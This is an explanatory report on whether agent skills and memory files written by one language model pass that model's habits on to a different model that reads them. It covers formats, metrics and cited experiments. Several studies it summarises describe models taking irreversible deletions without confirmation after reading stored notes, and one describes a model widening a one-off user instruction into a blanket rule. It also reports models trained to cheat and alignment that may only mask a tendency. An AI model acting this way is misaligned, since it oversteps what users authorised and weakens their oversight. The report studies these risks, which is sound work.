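# Whether agent skills and memories written by one model keep its dispositions when another model uses them

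## How agents store skills and memories outside the model

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. Many agents also keep files for their own later use. Some files hold procedures, such as how to fill in a PDF form, and others hold notes about a user or a project. They are stored outside the model, on a disk or in a database, so they don't change when a company retrains or replaces the model. The new model then reads what the old one wrote. Besides information, it may pick up preferences, habits, rules meant for every future session, goals and unsafe ways of working. Whether it does could depend on the model that wrote the file, the text itself or the model reading it. Distinguishing these possible causes first requires knowing how such files are created and how they get back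 into a model.

### Weights, context and files

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. They determine how the model responds to any text, and ordinary use does not change them. The context is the text the model currently has to work with: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the documents opened so far, and the model's own earlier replies. It can hold only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it does not carry over to a new session. Anthropic notes in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that each session begins with a fresh context window. What Claude worked out in one session is therefore in neither the weights nor the context of the next, unless it was saved to a file and the software loads that file into the context.

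An *artifact* is a skill, note or other record that an agent stores outside the model and loads later. A *skill* is a stored procedure for a kind of task, written as instructions, code or both. A *memory store* is the collection of saved notes, records or transcripts that an agent can read in later sessions.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly compares the model to a processor, the agent software around it to an operating system, and a skill to an application that runs on top without altering either. The comparison gets the layers right, but a model interprets a skill's text rather than executing it exactly, as a processor does an application. According to Anthropic, Claude treats the instructions and notes that Claude Code loads as context, not as enforced configuration, and may pick arbitrarily between two instructions that contradict each other. The effect of a skill or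 memory therefore depends on the model that reads it as well as on its wording.

### A skill, from folder to script

The most widely used format for skills is Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025. A skill is a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file starts with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions come next and can take any form. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified".

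Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how an agent uses a skill for PDF documents. When the agent starts, the software copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the context, taking up about 100 tokens per skill. When a user asks for help with a PDF, Claude judges from the description that the skill is relevant and reads SKILL.md with a shell command, which adds the full instructions to the context (the recommended length is under 5,000 tokens). SKILL.md refers to a second file, forms.md, which Claude opens only if the task involves filling in a form. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Claude can run it without loading the script or the PDF into its context.

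The reading model uses its judgement twice in this sequence, first to decide from a short description whether to open the skill, and then to work out what the instructions require in the case at hand. The script, by contrast, is deterministic, so it extracts the same fields whichever model runs it. If its author left out a check, that check remains missing, and a model that runs the script without reading it has no opportunity to notice.

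The format has no field for the model that wrote a skill. Authors can add other details under a general metadata heading, where the specification's example lists an organisation as author and a version number. O'Reilly mentions a model field, but it selects the model that will run the skill. Someone who finds a two-year-old skill folder can usually establish where it came from, but may be unable to tell whether a person, an old model or a recent one drafted the text.

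### A memory file, from writing to reading

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes the equivalent cycle for notes. A developer turns on the tool by adding one line to the request to the model. Anthropic's system then adds an instruction, partly in capitals, telling Claude to view its memory directory before doing anything else and to record its progress there, because its context might disappear at any moment.

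If a user asks Claude to remember that a customer, Acme Corp, prefers follow-ups by email, Claude issues a "create" command with a file name and the text of the note. Claude can't access the disk directly, so the developer's application carries out the command on storage the developer controls and returns a success message. Other commands let Claude replace a passage, insert a line, or rename and delete files.

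The model reads the stored files in a later conversation, which starts with an empty context. In Anthropic's example, a user wants help with a customer service ticket. Claude asks to view the directory, and the application lists two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies. Claude opens the guidelines, reads the line "Always address customers by their first name", and prepares to draft an answer that follows it. Claude can't tell from the line whether, for example, a manager dictated it or an earlier Claude generalised from a single ticket.

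The memory directory is not tied to the model that wrote its contents. The tool works with every Claude model from Claude 4 onwards, and a later conversation continues from the same memory as long as the application serves the same store. If a developer changes the model name in the request, the new model can therefore read all the notes the previous model left.

Claude Code keeps notes without any such set-up, because its automatic memory is on by default in local sessions. Claude sorts what it saves into four types: facts about the user and their preferences, feedback (corrections and approaches the user confirmed), the state of a project, and pointers to outside information. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a file that indexes the notes, whichever comes first, and Claude opens individual notes when it needs them. If the index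 grows past the limit, the software returns an error with instructions for Claude to rewrite it, keeping each entry to one line and merging or removing stale ones. If several models have used the same notes in succession, the notes may therefore contain edits from all of them.

Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but it keeps memory files until the user or Claude edits or removes them. A note can therefore remain after the conversation that would have explained it has been deleted. Claude Code records the time of the last change on many notes, so a user or a later model can at least guess which generation of Claude was in use then.

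### Who writes and who reads

The *writer* is the model that produced an artifact. The *reader* is the model that acts with the artifact in its context. They may be the same model on different days, two versions of a model from one company, or models from rival companies.

Many artifacts have a human author. In Claude Code, people write their instructions in CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes in a separate memory directory. But Claude may also write the first draft of CLAUDE.md, because the /init command has it study a codebase and draft the file for the user to refine. Anthropic also advises users to ask Claude, in the middle of a task, to capture its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. The company hopes that agents will eventually write, test and revise skills without human help, and so "codify their own patterns of behavior". It presents this as a benefit, and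 such codified patterns are the subject of this report. Voyager (2023), an early agent that wrote its own skills, played Minecraft, saved working programs to a skill library and used them in later tasks.

Automatic optimisers are a third source of skills. *KV-Skill* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names several. Trace2Skill extracts procedures from the records of an agent's runs, while GEPA and SkillOpt revise a text according to how well a model performs with it. SkillOpt edits a skill using a checker's verdicts on the model's answers. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, accuracy on the LiveMath mathematics benchmark was 32.3 per cent without any skill, 33.1 with the original skill and 52.0 with SkillOpt's version. Because optimisers like SkillOpt select for the score, any working habit that raises it can end up in the text, even if nobody would have thought to recommend it.

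### Artifacts that cross from one model to another

On December 18, 2025, Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard, and its competitors adopted it. The standard's website, Agent Skills, advertises that a skill can be built once and used in any compatible agent. By April 2026, the site's *Client Showcase* listed 33 products that read the format, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Mistral's Vibe. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* and Google's *Agent Skills* both describe the feature as based on the open standard. Some listed products, such as OpenHands and Goose, work with models from many suppliers, so users can switch models while keeping the same product and skill folder.

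Moving a skill between agents takes very little work. GitHub (2026) released a command that installs the same skill for Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex or Gemini CLI, and the user selects the agent with one option. The command writes the skill's repository, version and a fingerprint of its contents into SKILL.md so that users can detect later changes. GitHub calls skills "executable instructions that shape how AI agents behave" and warns that it does not verify them. Companies also publish skills for general use. Google Cloud (2026), for example, opened a repository of thirteen skills about its own products.

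Willison had Claude Opus 4.5 create a skill for building plugins for Datasette, a data-publishing tool, and then copied the folder into the skills directory of OpenAI's Codex with a single command. An OpenAI model could then work from instructions that an Anthropic model had written. (Researchers have separately measured whether a skill helps the model that receives it as much as the one that used it before.) Project instructions are just as easy to reuse across agents. Claude Code can read AGENTS.md, which other coding agents use for the same purpose, and its /init command adds the relevant parts of a project's Cursor or Copilot rules to the new CLAUDE.md.

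Personal memories also began to move between assistants in 2026, when Anthropic and Google each built an import tool to win users from competitors. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt for the user to paste into the old assistant. With it, the user requests every stored memory, in their own words where possible, including rules of the form "always do X" or "never do Y" and the user's corrections to the assistant's behaviour. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts what it considers important and stores it as separate entries. Claude may not keep personal details, because its memory focuses on work.

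The old assistant writes the export, and Claude selects from it. The corrections in the export were addressed to the old assistant. For example, a user may have told it to be brief because it was long-winded. Claude receives that correction whether or not it has the same fault, and if it is already terse, it may become too terse. The import can therefore carry traces of the old model's habits even though nobody set out to describe them.

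Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, describes a Google prompt that asks the old assistant to summarize the user's preferences, which leaves more of the wording to that assistant than Anthropic's request for verbatim entries does. Users can also upload their whole chat history to Gemini. *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives the steps for ChatGPT and Claude, and Gemini accepts compressed files of up to 5 gigabytes. A chat history includes the old assistant's replies, so uploading it gives Gemini a large sample of how another model writes and reasons. Google launched the tools in March 2026, but not in Europe, and PPC Land (2026) reported that they reached the United Kingdom on April 29. The setting used to write a summary also affects what is transferred. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* reports that ChatGPT's "Thinking"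 mode can write a more thorough summary than the automatic setting.

### Why text moves and internal states do not

All of this works because the files are text. Every language model converts text into its own internal numbers, so any model can read a sentence that another model wrote. The drawback, as Han and colleagues point out, is that each reader has to do the conversion again, and a correct procedure can still fail because the model cannot reliably carry it out from a written description.

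Their alternative, KV-Skill, stores the skill as numbers that the model can use directly. They run the model once over the text of the skill and record its internal state at every token, at each of several layers. For a text of $N$ tokens and a model whose states have $d$ components, this gives a matrix $H$ of size $d \times N$ at each layer. Later, during a task, a small trained interface turns the model's current state into a query $q$ and computes

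$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\, H\,(H^{\top} q).$$

The product $H^{\top} q$ measures how closely the query aligns with each stored state. Multiplying it by $H$ gives a mixture of the stored states weighted by that alignment, which the interface scales and adds to the model's current state. The skill's text no longer needs to be in the context. On LiveMath, Qwen3.5-4B scored 77.2 per cent with the skill in this form and 52.0 per cent with the same skill as text.

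The gain comes with a loss of portability. The entries of $H$ are coordinates in one model's internal space. Another model's states may differ in size, and even if the size matches, the same coordinates may not represent the same things. Han and colleagues therefore derive a new matrix for each model from the shared source text. They also train KV-Skills from task results alone, without source text. A new model would need new training for a skill of that type, since there is no text to convert.

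A change of model thus makes stored internal states useless until somebody rebuilds them, which is a chance to check what they contain. Text files keep loading without being rebuilt. An artifact from before the change is a *legacy artifact*, and companies know that these cause trouble. O'Reilly advises developers to re-evaluate their skills when the model changes, and Claude Code has an audit command that looks for instructions written for older models, among other things. The audit runs when a user asks for it, and it changes nothing until the user tells Claude to apply the edits. Otherwise, the new model starts its first session with access to the old skills, rules and notes, which raises the question of which model's behaviour results.

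## What it means for a text to carry a disposition

Suppose a new model inherits its predecessor's notes and, in its first session, deletes a folder without asking the user. The old model may have had a habit of not asking, which influenced what it wrote in the notes. Or the user may have once told the old model not to ask, and the notes accurately record that instruction. Or the notes may be harmless, and the new model read too much into them. The new model deletes the folder in all three cases, but only in the first has the text carried a disposition from one model to another.

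### Dispositions, masks and mimickers

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) uses this example to illustrate that dispositions concern what an object would do, whether or not it ever does it. On the usual account, a disposition has a stimulus condition (here, a blow) and a manifestation (shattering). Words like "fragile" leave both vague, so philosophers often use an explicit form such as "disposed to break when struck". Claims about a model's dispositions need to be just as explicit. "Careless" is too vague to test, but a researcher can test whether a model is "disposed to delete files without asking when a user requests a clean-up" by counting how often it does so.

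The simplest analysis treats the disposition as a conditional, so that "the glass is disposed to break when struck" means "the glass would break if someone struck it." This analysis has trouble with a well-packed glass, which would survive the blow even though most people would still call it fragile. The packing *masks* the disposition by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the breakage, without changing the glass itself. A *mimicker* makes an object behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. In a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, a Hater of Styrofoam hears the distinctive sound of a struck styrofoam dish and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if someone struck it, although it isn't fragile.

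A file in the context can mask a model's disposition or imitate one the model lacks, without changing its weights. For example, a rule to ask before every deletion can mask a careless model's habit of deleting without asking, while a rule to delete without asking can make a careful model behave like a careless one.

Some philosophers deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is instead disposed to break when struck without the packing. For an experimenter, this is mostly a reason to state the conditions in full. A model may ask at one rate with an empty memory directory and at quite another with a full one, and neither is its "real" rate.

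A later proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Manley and Wasserman, holds that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. Dispositions can then vary in degree, which suits language models because they can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs. The standard objection is that nobody knows how to weigh or count infinitely many possible cases. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing a finite set of test situations, but the rate they report then applies only to that set.

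The mix of tasks in a test can greatly change the average gap it finds between notes and transcripts. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models memories of low-stakes chores, then tested them on tasks where acting without a check would do harm. On tasks with a single item, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with their own notes as with transcripts of the same conversations. On tasks where the agent applied a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83 per cent of the time with either.

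### Has alignment training removed a tendency or hidden it?

If a model misbehaves less often after alignment training, the training may have removed the tendency to misbehave, or may have only suppressed it in the situations that the developers test.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found something close to the philosophers' mask. Tam compared the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after alignment training. Before the training, the model had a structured internal direction for partisan politics. The training left this structure in place but cut the path from it to the model's output. The finding shows that behaviour can change while the underlying structure stays intact, though the study covers only one model and one topic. It is less clear whether the structure amounts to a hidden wish to take sides, since part of it is knowledge of party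 politics, which a neutral assistant needs anyway.

A behavioural test is to train the model further and see whether the tendency returns. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on insecure code to make it misbehave, after which 29.5 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers cut this to 3.8 per cent, and a standard reinforcement learning method cut it to 3.2 per cent. Although these rates were similar, renewed training on 18,000 insecure-code examples raised the fine-tuned model's rate to 14.8 per cent and the other's to 6.3 per cent. A third method, PEARL, kept the rate below 2 per cent throughout.

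The rebound does not prove that the old tendency was still there, because insecure code would probably misalign an untouched model as well. He and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, using a model they had trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers. Fine-tuning reduced its cheating rate to 5.9 per cent, and further training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating then raised it to 11.1 per cent. But the original model had followed the hints in 26.1 per cent of cases before it was taught to cheat, so the rise may be a return to its ordinary behaviour. The safer conclusion is that two models with nearly the same rate now can differ in how easily the behaviour returns.

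This matters for old files in two ways. First, if training has only masked a tendency, an old file might supply the conditions under which it reappears. PEARL trains a model to recover from the middle of a bad answer that it did not choose to begin. A model that loads an old transcript is in a similar position, because it continues from what another model did, but He and colleagues did not test stored files, so whether the training would help there is unknown. Second, even removing the tendency completely would not protect a new model from an old instruction, just as the styrofoam dish breaks even though it is not fragile.

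### Five things a text can hold

Stored text mixes several kinds of content, and some of it reflects the writer much more than the rest. In one of the sessions that Liang and colleagues ran, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete a helper script and said "you should prioritize speed here". Claude's note begins with a *fact*: the user had written a script that morning and had Claude delete it. This comes from the task, and any accurate writer could have recorded it. Claude then states a *goal*, which is a priority or outcome to pursue by whatever means the reader chooses. It writes that the user "values speed" and prefers fast execution to extra confirmation steps. The user had asked for speed only on this job and had not mentioned confirmation. The goal therefore partly reflects how Claude generalises, even though it is written as a description of the user.

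Facts can carry traces of the writer too. A *fact* here is a statement whose truth doesn't depend on who wrote it, such as the date on an invoice, whereas "probably a duplicate" is a judgement. *Rosetta Memory* (2026), which describes a system for moving memories between models, reports cases in which the stored text preserved the earlier model's uncertainty or its final answer. It recommends favouring neutral evidence over conclusions, so that the next model can reach its own.

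An *instruction* tells the reader what to do or not to do. It may come from the user, from the task (some software accepts steps in only one order) or from the writer's own taste. The reader can seldom tell which from the wording, as with the rule about customers' first names in Anthropic's example.

A *precedent* is a record of how somebody handled an earlier case. It reflects the habits of whoever did the work, and a reader can imitate it without being told to. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a series of shopping or travel-planning tasks and another finish it with the first model's full history in context. In the shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models normally mentioned the budget and verified its choices more often than the smaller one. With the smaller model's history in context, it did so hardly more often than the smaller model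 itself, although nobody had told it to check less. Summaries of the same histories shifted habits less than the full histories did, presumably because a summary leaves out most of the examples.

Finally, every stored text reflects what its writer thought worth keeping. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) describe how a model taking notes may record that Project A is due on Friday, merge that fact into another note, shorten it or leave it out. In a preliminary check, notes by a Qwen model retained 85.6 per cent of the evidence needed for later questions, while notes by a Llama model retained 64.5 per cent. This selection reflects the writer more than anything else in the file does, though no single line shows it. The software also affects what is kept, since it sets the size limit.

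Precedents and selections mostly reflect the model that acted or wrote, while facts mostly reflect the task. Instructions and goals can come from the user, the task or the writer, and a single sentence often mixes these sources. Readers can't reliably tell them apart from the file alone, so the question needs experiments.

### Store effect, author effect and direction

Let $p(R, m)$ be the rate at which reader $R$ shows a certain behaviour, over a fixed set of test situations, with artifact $m$ in its context. Let $m_W$ be the artifact that writer $W$ made from some history, and $m_R$ the artifact that the reader itself made from the same history. The *store effect* is the change compared with having no artifact:

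$$p(R, m_W) - p(R, \text{none}).$$

The *author effect* is the change compared with the reader's own artifact:

$$p(R, m_W) - p(R, m_R).$$

The two are connected, because the store effect is the sum of what the reader's own notes would have done and the author effect:

$$p(R, m_W) - p(R, \text{none}) = \big[p(R, m_R) - p(R, \text{none})\big] + \big[p(R, m_W) - p(R, m_R)\big].$$

The author effect follows the design that Goyal and Ray used for factual memory. To study an upgrade from model A to model B, they compared B reading A's store with B reading a store it had written itself, and reported the share of performance retained after the swap. Keeping the reader fixed prevents a difference in ability between the two models from being mistaken for a difference between their notes. Goyal and Ray also distinguish the model that did the job from the model that wrote the notes. If each model does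 the job and then takes notes, the two files don't record the same history, so they differ because of what happened as well as how each model writes.

An author effect shows that the writer made a difference, but not that the reader became more like the writer. For that, a third test compares the reader's new rate with the writer's own rate without artifacts:

$$\frac{p(R, m_W) - p(R, \text{none})}{p(W, \text{none}) - p(R, \text{none})}.$$

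The result is 0 if the reader's rate doesn't change and 1 if it matches the writer's. It is above 1 if the reader's rate moves past the writer's and below 0 if it moves away from it. Choi and colleagues use a closely related measure, but each model's baseline is its behaviour with its own history instead of an empty context. The numerator of their measure is therefore a kind of author effect that includes differences in what the two models did. They leave out behaviours on which the two models barely differ to begin with, because dividing by a tiny gap would produce huge, meaningless shifts.

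When many behaviours are measured at once, a text can change a reader model's behaviour without bringing it closer to the author's. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) gave models descriptions that other models had written of themselves, then recorded the readers' choices between pairs of options. The descriptions changed those choices more than unrelated prose of similar length did, but in 15 of 20 reader-author pairings the reader's choices ended up further from the author's than before. An experiment that measured only whether behaviour had changed would have counted those 15 as transfer.

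A text therefore carries its writer's disposition to the extent that it makes the reader behave more like the writer, and that this change depends on who wrote it. This definition does not locate the disposition in the file itself. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a disc that would cause a sensation of yellow if he came near it. We can say that the disc is disposed to influence him, that he is disposed to respond, or that the two have the disposition as a system, and in simple cases the choice makes no difference. For artifacts, the choice matters when the reader changes. *REM* (2026) gave the same stored experience to five coding models. The three weakest solved between 1.0 and 4.1 percentage points more problems with one form of it, while the two strongest did worse with every form tested, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5 to 39.4 per cent. Each model had essentially one run,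 so the pattern of gains and losses deserves more weight than the exact figures. Still, whether the memory was useful depended on which model used it, and the same may be true of whether a memory is safe.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They give the share of cases in which a model takes an irreversible action without asking the user to confirm.

| Model and notes | Skips confirmation |
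|---|---|
| Old model, no notes | 20% |
| New model, no notes | 2% |
| New model, its own notes | 50% |
| New model, old model's notes | 60% |

The store effect, measured between the second and last rows, is 58 points. The new model's own notes on the same history would have raised the rate by 48 points, so the author effect is the remaining 10. Without that comparison, a reader might conclude that the old model had corrupted the new one. The new model's final rate is also three times the old model's 20 per cent, and on the third test it scores 58 divided by 18, or about 3.2. If it had simply taken on the old model's character, its rate should have stopped near 20 per cent, so most of the change comes from the new model following a record.

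The 10 points still need an explanation. Suppose the old model, with its own notes, skips confirmation in 70 per cent of cases (also invented). On the baselines that Choi and colleagues use, the new model has then moved from 50 to 60 per cent, halfway to the old model's 70. This is compatible with the overshoot, because the record raises both models far above their rates without notes and the old model's wording adds a little more.

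The other 48 points can't simply be attributed to the user either. If both models tend to turn "no need to check this time" into a general rule, their notes will be equally bad and the author effect won't include this fault. Comparing the notes with a plain transcript of the history helps to reveal it. On everyday tasks, Liang and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in under 1 per cent of cases without memory, 34 per cent with a transcript and 79 per cent with its own notes. Replacing the transcript with notes thus added about 45 points. Every model in the study read only its own notes, so the study shows large store effects but can't measure an author effect.

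Direct measurements of the writer's effect are scarcer. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) tested every pairing of two models as writer and reader. For summaries and structured notes, it ruled out any effect of the writer above 0.038 on its measure of usefulness. But those notes were almost useless to begin with, which left little room for the writer to make a difference. A similar problem arises when the behaviour being measured is already very common. If a reader's own notes lead it to skip confirmation 98 per cent of the time, another writer's notes can raise that rate by at most 2 percentage points.

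### Hard cases

A fixed script does the same thing for every model that runs it. If it empties a folder without first listing the contents, even a careful model that runs it will empty the folder unchecked, and the store effect may be very large. As with the styrofoam dish, something outside the model produces the result that its own carelessness would have produced. The decision to run the script may vary from reader to reader, so it helps to count it separately from what the code then does. The script can preserve its writer's lapse indefinitely, but only for that one operation, whereas a written rule can affect situations that its writer never thought of.

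A note may also correctly record a user's wish. The earlier note that Acme Corp prefers follow-ups by email should produce a large store effect, because without it a model has no reason to choose email. It should produce almost no author effect, because any competent writer would have saved the same thing. Here the memory is working as intended, so a large store effect is not evidence of an inherited disposition. Real notes often mix the user's wish with the writer's own additions. When a user who wanted some benchmark results deleted told Sonnet 4.6 to go ahead without checking, Claude noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Claude recorded a real wish but changed what Liang and colleagues call its scope, extending it from one deletion to actions in general.

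A list of the writer's past choices is almost pure precedent, and copying from it can look like perfect transfer. Babu and colleagues gave reader models another model's answers to 110 either-or questions, then asked them the same questions. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of choice, the readers' similarity to the writer rose from 0.863 to 0.960. Two runs of the same model score about 0.98. When the list covered only about half of the questions and the readers were tested on the other half, similarity was 0.855, no better than with no list. The readers had copied the answers without picking up whatever produced them, so a test of disposition has to use situations that the artifact doesn't cover. In an earlier version of the lists, the chosen option always came first, and readers began to favour whichever option came first in new questions, a habit that came from the layout of the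 text rather than from either model.

By contrast, readers of Choi and colleagues' shopping histories did carry habits over to new purchases. But those purchases closely resembled the earlier ones, and a full history shows an agent's work step by step, unlike a list of verdicts.

The hardest case to detect is a warning that the writer left out. Suppose the history included a remark that a certain folder holds the only copy of some records, and the old model left it out of its notes. An audit will find nothing, because no line in the file is wrong. Only a comparison with notes that another writer made from the same history can reveal the omission, which then contributes to the author effect. If both writers left the warning out, the comparison will miss it too. A single omission may also be an accident, so calling it a disposition would require evidence that the writer regularly drops warnings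 across many histories.

A more capable reader can sometimes make up for the loss by inspecting the folder. If it has only the notes, its ability helps very little. *MemoryTax* (2026) had three models answer questions from a memory store that GPT-4o-mini had written in Zep, a system that keeps facts as a graph. GPT-4o-mini and the much newer GPT-6 Luna both scored 43 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 45. When Opus 5.5 had written the store, the three models scored 66, 71 and 87 per cent respectively.

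## Whether facts and procedures survive a change of model

The *MemoryTax* scores suggest that a model that writes poor memories can limit even a model that uses memories well. The usual size of such losses is a useful benchmark for dispositions, because notes and skills exist to carry facts and procedures, and researchers can score both exactly by checking whether a recalled deadline is right or a task succeeds. If even this content transfers poorly, there is little reason to expect a faint habit of the old model to survive intact.

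### Swapping the writer of factual notes

Goyal and Ray prepared 48 scripted histories and 160 questions about each. The questions covered plain facts, facts that changed over time, contradictions, aliases and links between several facts. The answers were random codes, so a model could not get them right by chance or from its training data. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, served as writer and reader in every combination.

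The test compared four ways of storing a history. The first two involve no writer, so the reader gets either the full transcript or the eight chunks that a search program ranks as most relevant to the question. In the third, a model compresses the history into free-form notes of at most 128 kibibytes, roughly 130,000 characters. In the fourth, the model supplies only the value in each record of a fixed schema, such as "project A, deadline, value".

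For a change from model A to model B, the main measure is the share of performance that B retains:

$$\text{retained}(A \to B) = \frac{\text{accuracy of } B \text{ with } A\text{'s store} - c}{\text{accuracy of } B \text{ with its own store} - c}$$

Here $c$ is the accuracy of pure guessing, which is effectively zero in this test. A value of 0.8 means B keeps 80 per cent of the accuracy it would have had with its own memory, and a value above 1 means B is more accurate with the inherited memory. The difference between the two accuracies is the author effect, measured on recall.

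| Format | Reader | Accuracy with its own store | Accuracy with the other model's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Qwen lost 13.3 points when it inherited Llama's notes, keeping about 72 per cent of its accuracy. Llama gained 9.9 points from Qwen's notes, reaching about 126 per cent. Before collecting the main data, Goyal and Ray predicted that inherited notes would lower retained performance by more than five points on average. The average instead rose slightly, because the two large effects cancelled out. A developer who checked only the average would have seen no problem and shipped the upgrade from Llama to Qwen, despite the 13.3-point loss.

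The fixed-schema records barely changed, presumably because the schema left the writer little to decide. But Goyal and Ray built the schema from the event fields of the test histories, so it suited the questions unusually well. A real user's history has no predefined fields, and a half-finished plan or a reason for a decision may not fit a fixed schema.

Retained performance is also a relative measure, so it doesn't account for information that both writers leave out. With the full transcript, Llama answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen 91 per cent, far more than either did with free-form notes, whichever model wrote them.

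### Where the facts go missing

Goyal and Ray located the loss by asking the questions again with better evidence, supplied in two steps. Readers of free-form notes fell an average of 58.4 points short of perfect accuracy. Giving them exactly the stored items that contained the answer recovered 3.6 points, the part lost in searching the notes. Giving them the original event instead recovered another 46.7 points, so about 80 per cent of the shortfall arose when a model wrote the notes. The remaining 8.1 points were lost even when readers had the original event.

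Unfamiliar wording seems to have mattered very little, since accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style. Qwen could read the original notes, but they lacked the facts it needed.

Old notes may be hard to repair after an upgrade. In the repair test, the new model had to bring the old memory up to 90 per cent of the accuracy it would get from a store built from scratch for it. Rewriting the notes without the original history did not reach that target in any of the 48 cases, in either direction. With the history, Qwen reached it in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama reached it in none, because every attempt hit the output limit before finishing, so a higher limit might have changed the result.

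Qwen's notes had helped Llama more than Llama's own notes had, so Llama's rewriting probably failed because it damaged the notes. In a separate test, Llama dropped exact identifiers from 46 per cent of the notes it rewrote. This is a reason for caution whenever a model tidies up its predecessor's notes, as Claude does when the index of its memory files grows too long.

An agent can also seem to forget when its notes and language model are unchanged. Many systems find relevant passages with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings. When Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model, accuracy rose by 11.9 points if they converted the whole store to the new version, but by only 5.0 if they converted half. The software raised no error because the old and new lists had the same length. An experimenter who changes the embedding model along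 with the language model could easily mistake a change in search for a difference between the language models.

The study covers one pair of similarly sized models, both small by 2026 standards, and histories short enough to fit into their contexts. A frontier model would presumably omit less. The facts were scripted and each had one correct answer, so the test doesn't measure how well a priority or a tone would survive a change of model.

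### Skills that change hands

Procedures transfer better than those free-form notes, at least when they have been tested. In *SKILL-DISCO*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turn records of successful runs into small libraries of Python functions. Five functions covered ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and twenty covered WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Each function had to pass a check on further tasks before it entered the library.

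Six models then used the libraries unchanged, and no success rate fell in either setting. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 54.5 to 98.5 per cent on the chores, above the 96.3 per cent that GPT-4o achieved without the library. GPT-5-chat, a later model that already beat GPT-4o on the web tasks, improved on those tasks from 32.5 to 37.0 per cent.

These are store effects. The other five models never wrote libraries of their own, so this experiment can't show whether they would have done as well or better with them. How GPT-4o wrote the skills clearly mattered, though. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o derive skills from each run separately, without merging what many runs had in common, the library grew to 43 overlapping functions. GPT-4o's success rate on the chores dropped from 99.3 to 53.0 per cent, far below its rate with no skills.

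*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) also varied the model that wrote the skills. Models from the Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax families each wrote a set of skills, which were short programs that chain several tool calls. Each model then attempted eight hard tasks with each of the four sets, making 16 pairings of writer and reader. With Claude's skills, all four readers solved every task and used 54 to 81 per cent fewer tokens than they did without skills. With MiniMax's skills, the change in token use ranged from an 18 per cent decrease to a 48 per cent increase. With only eight tasks per pairing, a single failure moves the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, but the gap in token use is unlikely to be due to chance.

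Gemini's skills cut Claude's token use by 69.2 per cent, but Gemini's own by only 14.8 per cent. So a capable model can get more out of a middling skill than the model that wrote it does. Chen and colleagues still conclude that the quality of the model that writes a skill matters more than the ability of the model that uses it.

### Strong writers and weak readers

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison in both directions. Its agents worked in a simulated hospital records system, where they had to look up patient data and place orders in exactly the right form. After each batch of tasks, the model that had done the work proposed changes to its own small skill library. The other models then used the finished library without further changes. The table gives success rates in per cent, first on types of task that the model that wrote the library had practised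 and then on types it had not.

| Library written by | Read by gpt-oss-120b | Read by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Read by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no library) | 40.6 / 8.7 | 54.2 / 18.1 | 45.1 / 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.8 / 56.3 | 79.7 / 36.1 | 72.4 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65.6 / 57.8 | 71.4 / 41.7 | 69.3 / 58.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0 / 77.8 | 76.6 / 71.1 | 85.4 / 80.6 |

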